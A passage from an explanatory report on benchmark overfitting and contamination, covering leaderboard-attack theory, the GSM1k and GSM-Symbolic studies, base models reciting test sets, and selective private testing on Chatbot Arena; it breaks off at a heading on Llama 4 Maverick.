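The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's leaderboard algorithm, publishes a new score only if it clearly beats the record. Allouah and Duchi relay Blum and Hardt's argument that researchers who respond mainly to clear improvements behave like the Ladder without meaning to. These researchers drop a model that falls short of the record and ignore how far short it fell, so they never use the small score differences that the majority-vote attack depends on.

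This explanation is plausible, but it describes how researchers behave without measuring it. Researchers also seem to act on small differences, such as Cutout's original gain of about 0.1 points on CIFAR-10. The Ladder's guarantee, a margin of about 10 points for 10,000 submissions, is too weak to explain why so little overfitting appeared on ImageNet.

Tijana Zrnic and Moritz Hardt (2019) considered researchers with limited memory. According to Mania and colleagues' summary of the work, the guarantees improve if, for example, a researcher can't make arbitrary use of answers from far in the past. In the majority-vote attack on 10,000 coin-flip questions, an attacker who remembered only the last 100 of the 1,000 sheets would gain about 3 points instead of 10.

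Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, call this an interesting hypothesis about the sociology of researchers but consider it ultimately untestable, and they say it gives no guidance on how to spot overfitting. Another problem is that a field can forget a paper but keep its methods. Arora and Zhang note that two later image models, ResNet and DenseNet, inherited their training and testing procedures from AlexNet. If AlexNet's designers had fitted those procedures to the test images, the later models would have inherited the overfitting too.

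### Models with short descriptions

Arora and Zhang's explanation depends on how much information someone needs to rebuild the final model. It requires no assumptions about how many models researchers tried or what they remembered.

A description of L bits can pick out at most 2^L models. If the person reading it knows nothing about the test set, those 2^L models are effectively fixed in advance, so the union bound applies to all of them. On a test set of n examples, the true error rate then exceeds the measured one by at most about a constant times √(L/n).

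This is useful only because a researcher can describe a network's training procedure instead of listing its millions of parameters. The reader runs that procedure on the public training data from a new random start and gets different parameters with similar accuracy.

The length of the description depends on what the reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine an expert who, like Rip van Winkle, who slept for years, knows everything discovered before the test set was created and nothing discovered since. This expert needs no explanation of "Train with momentum 0.9", because momentum, a way of smoothing parameter updates, is older than ImageNet. Researchers invented batch normalization after ImageNet and may have adopted it because it raised ImageNet scores, so the description has to spell it out, which takes about 100 bits.

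Arora and Zhang wrote such a description for ResNet-152, which has an error rate of 4.49% on ImageNet's validation split when allowed five guesses per image. With 95% confidence, their bound is

true error ≤ measured error + √(2 ln 2 · p(1 − p) · (L + log₂(C/δ)) / n),

where n is 50,000, δ is 0.05, C = 5,000 is the longest description they allow, and p is the value of the bound itself. They counted the English in two ways, at one bit per character and at ten bits per word. They also tried treating AlexNet as known to the reader, since its designers appear to have developed it before they could have used the 2012 test data.

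| What the reader knows | Counting rule for English | Description length | Upper limit on true error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | One bit per character | 426 bits | 7.39% |
| AlexNet | Ten bits per word | 556 bits | 7.89% |
| Nothing from AlexNet | One bit per character | 729 bits | 8.49% |
| Nothing from AlexNet | Ten bits per word | 1,032 bits | 9.49% |

Overfitting accounts for at most 3 to 5 points, no matter how many models the field tried before this one. Searching for lucky seeds barely raises this limit, because specifying the best of 10,000 seeds takes only about 13 more bits.

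By the same reasoning, the majority-vote attack is unusual because every submission adds about one bit of information about the test to the attacker's final sheet. Rebuilding that sheet from 1,000 random ones takes 1,000 bits, one for each sheet to record whether it was reversed. The whole design of ResNet-152 can be described in about 1,000 bits or fewer, and much of that description has nothing to do with the test images.

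The bound is still loose, since it allows ResNet-152's true error rate to be more than twice the measured one. The count also involves judgment, because Arora and Zhang assumed one bit per character for technical English and did not measure it. Finally, the reader of the description must already have the training data. If a language model's builders gathered its training text after the test appeared, the description would have to include that text or a short recipe for collecting it independently of the test.

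### Many ways to be best

The Ladder argument assumes that a benchmark has one ranking and therefore one record to beat. Many language-model benchmarks report scores on several tasks, and users may weight the tasks differently. A model that doesn't set a record for average score may still be the best for someone who cares mostly about mathematics.

Allouah and Duchi studied how large a test set must be to track the best score so far under any weighting of the criteria that a user requests. For a fixed number of criteria, the required size grows in proportion to log k, where k is the number of submissions, as it does for models fixed in advance. The required size rises exponentially with the number of criteria until that number reaches a constant times log k. From there, it grows in proportion to √k, as it does for answering k arbitrary adaptive questions, so the Ladder no longer has an advantage.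 For a million submissions, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000. These rates assume a fixed accuracy and confidence and leave out constants, so they don't give the exact number of criteria at which a real benchmark becomes unsafe.

The result depends on what Allouah and Duchi call frontier capacity. This is the length of the longest sequence of models in which each new model beats all the earlier ones by a fixed margin under some allowed weighting. Their example has three models and two criteria, and lower scores are better.

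| Weighting | Model 1, scores (0.1, 0.9) | Model 2, scores (0.4, 0.4) | Model 3, scores (0.9, 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both criteria equally | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Second criterion only | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Model 2 beats model 1 by 0.1 when both criteria count equally. Model 3 would not set a record under that weighting, but it wins by 0.3 when only the second criterion counts. All three models can therefore appear in a sequence with a margin of 0.1. A leaderboard that used only equal weights would give no new information about model 3.

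A long sequence of this kind lets a developer extract information from the test set. For each question about the hidden data, the developer takes the next model in the sequence and shifts all its scores slightly, by an amount that depends on the answer. The model is sure to be the best under its own weighting, so the leaderboard has to report its score, and the developer can work out the answer from it. Even if the leaderboard publishes only the winner's name, the developer can submit pairs of models, one encoding the unknown answer and the other a known threshold, and find the answer by binary search.

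Organisers can reduce the capacity by restricting how users can weight the criteria. With a margin of 0.1, a single score allows at most 11 models in the sequence. If users can rank models by any one of ten criteria but can't combine them, the maximum is 101. If they can combine criteria in any way, the maximum can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. However, the restriction prevents some users from comparing models on the mixture of tasks they need.

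### Attacks on four language benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi also attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. They chose two models with different strengths and built thousands of routers, which are rules that send each question to one of the two models. The routers chose at random, so any success at picking the better model was luck. Allouah and Duchi submitted all the routers, kept those that received favourable feedback, and combined them by majority vote into a final router.

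The attacker saw only some of the scores. With scalar feedback, the leaderboard published a router's average score only if it set a new record. With Pareto feedback, it published a router's scores on all the criteria unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Allouah and Duchi split each benchmark's questions into a reused part, which supplied the feedback, and a held-out part. They counted a final router as a false winner if it ranked first against the genuine models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. The table shows the share of 250 trials that produced a false winner.

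| Benchmark | Submissions | False winners, Pareto feedback | False winners, scalar feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 2,048 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 32,768 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial. Even with scalar feedback, reacting only to new records still produced a false winner about half the time. The original Ladder also requires a new record to beat the old one by a minimum margin. When Allouah and Duchi added a minimum improvement of half a point on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell to 8.4% with scalar feedback but only to 66.8% with Pareto feedback. A larger minimum produced fewer false winners but could also hide real improvements.

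These attacks show that reacting only to models that are best in some respect gives weak protection against a determined attacker, but Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary developers overfit in this way. Few developers would submit thousands of random routers, and real models may be too similar to produce long sequences of different winners. The ImageNet and Kaggle studies can't settle the question because they mostly tested progress on a single score. To settle it, researchers would have to trace which comparisons on individual tasks guided the design of later models, then check whether those models' gains hold on fresh questions from the same source.

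## Did language models overfit GSM8K and other public tests?

Contamination was hardly a concern in the ImageNet and Kaggle studies, but it is a serious risk for large language models. These models are first pre-trained, which means that gradient descent adjusts them to predict the next word or part of a word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the open web. A company that collects this text may also collect a benchmark's questions and answers, even if nobody meant to cheat.

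The explanations for the mild overfitting on ImageNet don't cover contamination. Most of them are about how much researchers can learn from test scores, and contamination can happen without anyone seeing a score.

### Heavy reuse of a secret test

SQuAD, a reading benchmark, shows how reuse alone affected a language test. Each question is about a Wikipedia passage, and the answer is a stretch of words from it. The organisers never published the test set. Developers uploaded their models, and the organisers ran them. For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) made a new test by repeating the original procedure on 48 other articles from the list used for the original, then ran more than 100 of the submitted models on it. The score, F1, measures how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in a reference answer.

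The old and new scores differed by 1.5 points on average, and by no more than 2.7 points for 95% of the models. The slope of the line relating them was 0.92. Miller and colleagues found no evidence of adaptive overfitting, but with this slope it could account for about 8% of each gain if the new questions were otherwise equivalent to the old ones. SQuAD also has a public development set, which developers used heavily to choose models. For all but three models, scores on that set closely matched scores on the secret test.

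Changing the source of the passages lowered the models' scores much more. The average drop was 3.8 points on passages from the *New York Times*, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. The researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, and their scores dropped by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points respectively.

### Rewriting GSM8K

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021, including 1,319 for testing. Solving them takes several steps but only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. GSM8K's test answers are public, unlike SQuAD's. Model builders often delete training text that overlaps too much with a benchmark, but outsiders can rarely check how well this works. Zhang, Da and colleagues therefore built a replacement, GSM1k, and kept it private (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School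 Arithmetic*, 2024).

Scale AI, which employed Zhang and colleagues, paid people to write the problems, and the project cost about $180,000. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with roughly the required number of solution steps and had to write a new one with the required number, without using a chatbot. A reviewer checked the new problem, and another person solved it without seeing the intended answer. If the two answers differed, Zhang and colleagues discarded the problem. This check and a final audit reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The researchers then removed 170 more so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, which left 1,205.

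The two sets look alike to people. Nineteen annotators tried to pick the one new problem out of groups of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen others solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. That is only about 60 problems from each set, too few to rule out a difference in difficulty of several points. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed also scored about the same on both sets, but one of them, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either, so it could hardly have shown a difference. GPT-4 and two of the three Claude 3 models did slightly better on the new problems, which is more reassuring.

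In the revised version of the study, 52 of 63 models scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, by up to 8 points. The table shows some of them, with scores in per cent and drops in points. The last column shows the same comparison with a different prompt, whose worked examples don't come from GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with the other prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
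| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3-medium (128k) | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.1 | 55.7 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

One model's lower score on the new problems is weak evidence of overfitting. For a model with 75% accuracy, the difference between its GSM8K score and its score on the new problems has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so chance alone could produce a three-point drop. Zhang and colleagues therefore put more weight on results across families of models. All six Phi models scored lower on the new problems, as did nine of the ten models made by the company Mistral.

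The other prompt weakens this pattern. Zhang and colleagues say that mostly the same families stand out with it, but none of Mistral's own models drops by more than 2.7 points, and Phi-3-medium's drop disappears. The standard prompt shows the model five problems from GSM8K's training set, which may help it more on GSM8K than on other tests. Math-Shepherd, which other researchers built on a Mistral model, is a much clearer case of overfitting because it loses over 7 points with either prompt.

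The strongest models of the time scored almost as well on the new problems as on GSM8K, which is the opposite of what growing adaptive overfitting would produce. Zhang and colleagues consider two explanations. The companies behind these models may have filtered their training data more carefully, or the models may have become good enough at arithmetic problems that having seen the test no longer mattered. They lean towards the second because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that Mistral protected only its largest model from contamination.

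A small gap between a model's scores on GSM8K and on new problems doesn't prove that its training data contained no GSM8K test problems. GPT-4o solved 93% of the new problems, so even memorizing every GSM8K answer could have raised its GSM8K score by only about 7 points.

### Why a gap need not mean memorised answers

To look for memorisation directly, Zhang and colleagues measured how readily each model would produce the text of GSM8K's test set. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, given everything before it. For a text of c characters made up of pieces x₁, x₂ and so on, they computed

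(1/c) · Σ log p(xᵢ | the pieces before xᵢ).

The value is higher when the model can predict the text more easily, which is usually the case for text it saw in training. Across models, the rank correlation between this value and the drop on GSM1k was 0.36, with a p-value of 0.03. (The abstract reports the same number as r², but the analysis reports it as the correlation itself.) So models that could predict the test text more easily tended to drop more, but the relationship was loose.

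Several models are exceptions. Of the models in this analysis, the GSM8K text was least predictable for one version of Mixtral 8x22B and most predictable for another, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.6 points. The text was very predictable for the Llemma models, but they showed hardly any gap. Their builders published the training data and reported a very small number of GSM8K problems in it, so some contamination did not produce a visible gap. The text was relatively unpredictable for Math-Shepherd, despite its large drop. Math-Shepherd learned from a second model that judged individual solution steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this second model passed on information about how to solve GSM8K problems, but not the problems themselves.

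The GSM1k paper mentions two other ways a gap can arise without any test question entering the training data. Model builders may collect training problems that closely resemble the benchmark, or they may save several checkpoints and keep the one that scores best on it. The second is adaptive overfitting of the kind that Fregonara and colleagues measured. A drop on GSM1k therefore combines several causes, and for most models the data don't separate them.

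A model whose score drops on new problems may still be able to do arithmetic. Phi-2 solved half of the new problems, nearly as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

### The same questions with different numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of GSM8K's test questions into templates with variable names and numbers, and set conditions to keep the answers sensible. They generated 50 versions of each question, which gave 50 tests of 100 questions, and ran 25 models on them. A model that has memorised the answer to a question, instead of learning how to solve it, should fail when the numbers change.

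Twenty-one of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions than the centre of their scores on the new versions. Changing only the names made little difference to average accuracy, while changing the numbers lowered it more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation. They also hypothesise that the models imitate solution steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

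The table shows results for seven of the models. If the original numbers were just another random choice from each template, the original score should usually fall within two standard deviations of the average.

| Model | Original 100 questions | Average of the 50 new tests | Standard deviation between tests | Gap in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0% | 82.5% | 2.9 | 2.3 |
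| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0% | 74.0% | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 1.6 | −0.9 |

Only Phi-3-medium is more than two standard deviations away. Mirzadeh and colleagues still reported statistically significant drops for the great majority of models, because they treated the original score as exact. Averaging 50 tests gives a precise figure for the new versions, but the original score comes from only 100 questions. Desi Ivanova and two colleagues objected to this in 2025 and argued for a test that allows for chance in both scores. In the current version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that extensive significance testing adds little to their main point, but concede that their results are not significant under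 Ivanova's assumptions.

The agreement among 21 models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 100 questions. If the original numbers happened to be slightly easier, most models would shift in the same direction. The new versions do have somewhat more three-digit answers, but this probably explains little, since two of the models were almost perfect at plain addition with numbers of up to four digits.

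Mirzadeh and colleagues also treat the variation between the 50 tests as a sign of fragile reasoning, but for Phi-3.5-mini it is about what we'd expect from a model that makes some mistakes. Its scores had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and the best and worst were about 15 points apart. A model that got each question right with probability 0.82, independently of the others, would have a standard deviation of 3.8 points on a 100-question test. The highest and lowest of 50 normally distributed scores are typically about 4.5 standard deviations apart, so a standard deviation of 3.4 points gives a gap of about 15 points. The variation does show that a model can solve one version of a question and fail another, which someone who had fully mastered the method would seldom do.

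The largest effect in GSM-Symbolic came from adding a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63% and o1-preview's to 77%, although GPT-4o had shown no gap when only the names and numbers changed. This is a problem of construct validity, since a high GSM8K score had suggested that a model could tell which facts matter. It has little to do with contamination. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how current ones would do.

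### Questions newer than the model

A question written after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data. MathArena therefore tests models on new mathematics contests as they are held, and LiveCodeBench continuously collects programming problems along with their publication dates. Researchers can use these dates to compare a model's accuracy on problems published just before and just after its training data ends. A sudden fall suggests contamination, especially if models with later training data don't show it at the same date.

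New questions have their own weaknesses. They may be harder than the old ones, as the new ImageNet images were, and there are often only a few of them. On a contest of 30 questions, the score of a model with 80% accuracy has a standard deviation of about 7 points. The questions also stop being new at the next round of training, when models can be trained on them.

Researchers can also alter existing tasks. In 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo built MaxxBench by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, ran two current models on both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the changes are as small as requiring lowercase filenames, which should hardly make a task harder for a programmer. But unlike GSM1k, the comparison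 did not use human solvers to check that both versions were equally hard, so some of the drop may come from extra difficulty. The rest may come from the models having trained on similar tasks rather than on the tests themselves.

Qin and colleagues found more specific signs of contamination in Terminal-Bench 4.0, which gives agents computer tasks and checks their work with hidden tests. On nine of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated a requirement that was in the hidden tests but not in its instructions or in anything it had read while working, compared with one task for its predecessor, Kimi K3. One task asked for a four-part harmonisation in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, its list included the ranges that the hidden test checks for all four voices, although the task doesn't mention any ranges.

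A model could guess some of the hidden rules from general knowledge, and the counts come from an automatic judge and a single attempt per task. In an earlier experiment, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules, and the model kept following the old rule, which makes guessing a less likely explanation.

### Models that write out the test

The strongest evidence in Qin and colleagues' November 2026 paper comes from base models, which have been pre-trained but not yet trained to act as assistants. A base model continues whatever text it receives. The researchers gave it a few solved examples and one test question, and switched off the signals that normally end an answer so that it kept writing until it reached a length limit. They then compared everything it wrote after its answer with the rest of the test set. They repeated this across 20 benchmarks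 and counted each test question once, however often it appeared.

A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, any answer options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer. The researchers ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. For a programming problem, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program didn't count.

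A model writing out test questions is better evidence of leakage than the predictability of the test text, because none of the leaked question appears in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, answered a question from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and then wrote 15 more questions in the order of the test set, 14 of which matched completely. It also reproduced a programming problem from HumanEval, including the original misspelling "examble". These outputs are hard to explain unless the training data contained copies of the tests.

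The four models differed widely. ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, 85.4% of OpenBookQA and 80.1% of GSM8K. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval but only 4.4% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base reproduced 9.1% and 6.7% of HumanEval, and almost nothing from most other benchmarks.

Qin and colleagues point out that a low figure doesn't show that a benchmark stayed out of training. A model may have learned from questions that it doesn't recite under this prompt. The length limit also matters, since the models had room for only a few extra questions on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. The strict rule can also miss exposure. On HumanEval+, which reuses HumanEval's questions with different reference solutions, ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the questions but only 6.1% with the matching solution.

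False alarms seem rare except on WinoGrande. Its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that sees one can write the other without having met it before. All four models "leaked" 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, and the researchers don't count this as evidence of contamination.

The method requires a model that outsiders can run without its usual stopping rules, and the study covers only these four, all from Chinese companies. According to the title, leakage is accelerating, but the researchers tested only one version of each base model, so their pre-training results can't show a trend.

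### How much did the leaked questions raise the scores?

Qin and colleagues also propose an adjusted score, Anti-Hack, which counts every leaked question as wrong but keeps it in the total. On average over the 20 benchmarks, ERNIE loses 16.6 points, MiMo 5.0, DeepSeek 1.5 and Hy3 1.3, and ERNIE falls from first place to last. More than a third of the loss for DeepSeek and Hy3 comes from WinoGrande, where the matches are not evidence of contamination.

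The adjustment overstates inflation because it assumes that a model would otherwise have failed every question it had seen. It is fairer to compare the model's scores on the leaked questions with its scores on the others. The published figures allow this comparison for ERNIE, and the last two columns of the table give the results.

| Benchmark | Share leaked | Published score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on leaked questions | Accuracy on the others |
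| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 100% | 100% (six problems) |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 92% | 86% |
| GPQA-Main | 34.6% | 59.2% | 32.8% | 76% | 50% |

On GSM8K, ERNIE still solved about 86% of the questions it didn't recite. Its published score may be about 5 points too high, whereas the Anti-Hack score is 74 points below it. On OpenBookQA, the possible overestimate is even smaller.

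The results were quite different on GPQA-Main, a set of graduate-level science questions. ERNIE's published score was 8 to 12 points above the other three models', but on the questions it didn't recite, it was right only half the time, about the same as the other models' overall scores. Leakage could account for nearly all of its lead. This fits Zhang and colleagues' suggestion about GSM8K that seeing the test matters less when a model can already solve the problems.

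These estimates assume that the two groups of questions are equally hard and that ERNIE hadn't seen the ones it didn't recite. The true inflation is larger if ERNIE had seen some of them, and smaller if the leaked questions are easier. Researchers could check whether the leaked questions are easier by scoring the other three models separately on the two groups.

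## Did private testing distort the Chatbot Arena ranking?

Public tests leak into training data because their questions stay the same. Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at UC Berkeley started in 2023, has no fixed questions. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two anonymous language models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a public ranking. In 2025, researchers reported that a few companies had been testing many unreleased models there and publishing only the best result. If so, a model's place in the ranking may partly reflect how many versions the company tested.

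### How votes become scores

Arena can't simply rank models by their share of wins, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would come out too high. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking players by the results of their matches. Each model i has a score Sᵢ, and its chance of beating model j depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Sⱼ − Sᵢ)/400)).

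A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their battles. With a 400-point lead, it should win ten for every one it loses.

Arena chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. At those scores, the number of battles each model won equals the number the formula predicts from the opponents it met. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a tie counts as half a win and half a loss for each model, and that Arena fixes the scale by giving Mixtral 8x7B a score of 1,114, because only differences between scores matter.

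A score based on few votes is noisy. On a natural-log scale, one vote between two equal models provides ½ × ½ = ¼ of statistical information, so the standard error after n votes is 2/√n. One unit on that scale is 400/ln 10, or about 174 Arena points, so the standard error is about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. To allow for this noise, Arena sets a model's rank to one plus the number of models that are clearly better.

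New votes also protect well against adaptive overfitting. A newly tested model starts with no votes, so its designers can't have fitted it to chance variation in the votes it will receive, even if they studied many earlier results. They can still learn what voters like in general. Chance biases the published score upward only when a company has scores for several models and publishes the highest.

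### Twenty-seven variants from Meta

For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues gathered records of 2 million battles among 243 models from 42 providers. Arena's published data leave out private variants, which are unreleased versions of a model that a company tests under an anonymous name. To find them, the researchers used a script that started 5,864 battles on the site between January and March 2025 and asked the models to identify themselves. Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the script shouldn't have affected the ranking.

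"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that accept images. These counts are approximate because they rely on the models' own answers about who made them, which are not always correct. Several of Arena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT, and some of the variants attributed to Meta named Meta only once or twice. Another 14 models never named a developer.

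Singh and colleagues then tried private testing themselves. They submitted two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model without telling the organisers that the copies were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

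Each identical copy's score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If these are 95% margins, two identical models should differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. The organisers made the same objection. But a company that can publish either score will publish 1,069, and it can benefit from doing so even if the difference isn't statistically significant. The 38-point gap between the two larger models is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably did like one more than the other.

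Private testing also gives companies data, because a company that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to it and can use those prompts for training. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that the top two providers received 19.2% and 20.4% of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, shared 29.7%. The organisers say they show the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve visitors' experience. That may explain much of the imbalance, but the leading companies still get the most data.

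### What Arena data can teach a model

To find out how much such data might help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. They took 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples for the last stage of training from Arena battles and kept everything else the same. They then tested the models on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B.

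| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled. If human voters had given the same verdicts, the gain would be about 205 points under the Bradley–Terry formula. But the judge was a language model, and the organisers object that a fixed test judged this way doesn't represent Arena. The study's final abstract is more careful on this point than the first version and describes the 112% relative gain as a gain on ArenaHard.

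Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gain was narrow. This is weak evidence, because training on conversations could make a model much better at conversation in general without improving its answers to multiple-choice questions. Requests from another chat service would have been a better comparison.

Some of Arena's questions also repeat from month to month. Of the requests that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025. A company with one month's data will therefore have seen some of the next month's questions, though not the votes on them. This mildly contaminates a benchmark that people had trusted partly because it seemed immune to contamination.

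Several of the researchers, including the lead author, had an interest in the outcome because they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclosed that they began the study after noticing that Arena was showing one of Cohere's models less often than commercial rivals. Their co-authors included researchers at Princeton, Stanford and other institutions. Much of the evidence consists of counts that Arena's organisers could check against their own records.

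### The organisers' reply

The organisers disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They say they favour no one, since every provider may test as many variants as the site has room for, and they point out that their rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But they also promise that a future version of the rules will "explicitly state" that all providers may test several variants. This suggests the existing rules were unclear on this point, and a smaller laboratory could easily have missed an option that Meta used 27 times.

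LMArena, as the organisation then called itself, adds that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because Singh and colleagues submitted private variants from Cohere for their experiments, and they say that the company had never submitted any before.

In response to criticism of selective reporting, the organisers said they publish a score only for the model that a company releases. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found this disappointing because it doesn't address the main complaint. The rule is meant to stop a company from advertising one model's score while releasing another, but a company can still test dozens of models, release whichever scored highest and leave the other scores unpublished.

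Their remaining argument is that luck adds only a few points to the winner's score, that new votes soon remove those points, and that any larger gain must come from a better model.

### How much of the gain is luck?

An early version of the study gives two estimates of how much private testing can raise the best score in a simulation. In one passage, testing 10 variants raises it by about 100 points, and in another, testing 20 raises it by about 50. They can't both be right for the same simulation, because testing more variants should not produce a smaller gain. If scores are normally distributed, the 100-point gain requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants, and the 50-point gain requires about 27.

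*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in defence of Arena, makes two fair objections: that the simulated gain depends entirely on the spread that Singh and colleagues chose, and that the simulation mixes luck in the votes with real differences between the variants.

If the variants are identical, the best one scores higher only by luck, and the two sides' estimates of that gain are close. The organisers calculate about 11 points for the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The formula in the early version of the study gives 17.7 for the same case, but it uses the upper bound √(2 ln N) in place of the expected value. Using the expected value gives about 14.

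For Meta's 27 variants, the best-of-N calculation gives an expected excess of about 2.0 standard errors, or 13 points at 3,000 votes each. Four models lay within the 17-point gap between Cohere's identical copies, so 13 points might raise a model about three places in a crowded part of the ranking.

Real variants differ in true score, though. If their true scores have a standard deviation of τ points, and voting noise adds an independent error with a standard deviation of σ = 6.3 points, the highest-scoring of 27 variants should lead the average variant by about 2.0 × √(τ² + σ²) points. On average, σ² / (τ² + σ²) of that lead is luck. All figures in the table are in Arena points.

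| Real spread between variants, τ | Winner's measured lead over the average variant | Part due to luck | Part that remains after many new votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 10 | 24 | 7 | 17 |
| 20 | 42 | 4 | 38 |
| 40 | 81 | 2 | 79 |

The more the variants really differ, the less luck contributes and the more a company gains by testing many of them. Nobody outside Meta knows which row describes its 27 variants. Cohere's two larger models suggest a substantial spread, but one pair isn't enough evidence to establish it.

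LMArena regards the lasting part of the gain as a success because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable if "best" means the model that Arena's visitors prefer. But a company can also raise its score by learning those visitors' tastes. Willison mentions that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do well. This tuning won't show up in new votes, because the new voters share the old ones' tastes. This is a problem of construct validity, and detecting it would require comparing the chosen variant with the rejected ones on other tasks.

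Unequal use of private testing can put models in the wrong order even if every vote is honest. Singh and colleagues simulated two companies. One made slightly better models on average but submitted only one, while the other tested several and published the best, which ranked higher. If each company's models really differ in quality, the published winner may deserve its place, but the ranking then compares one company's best attempt with another's typical one.

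### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

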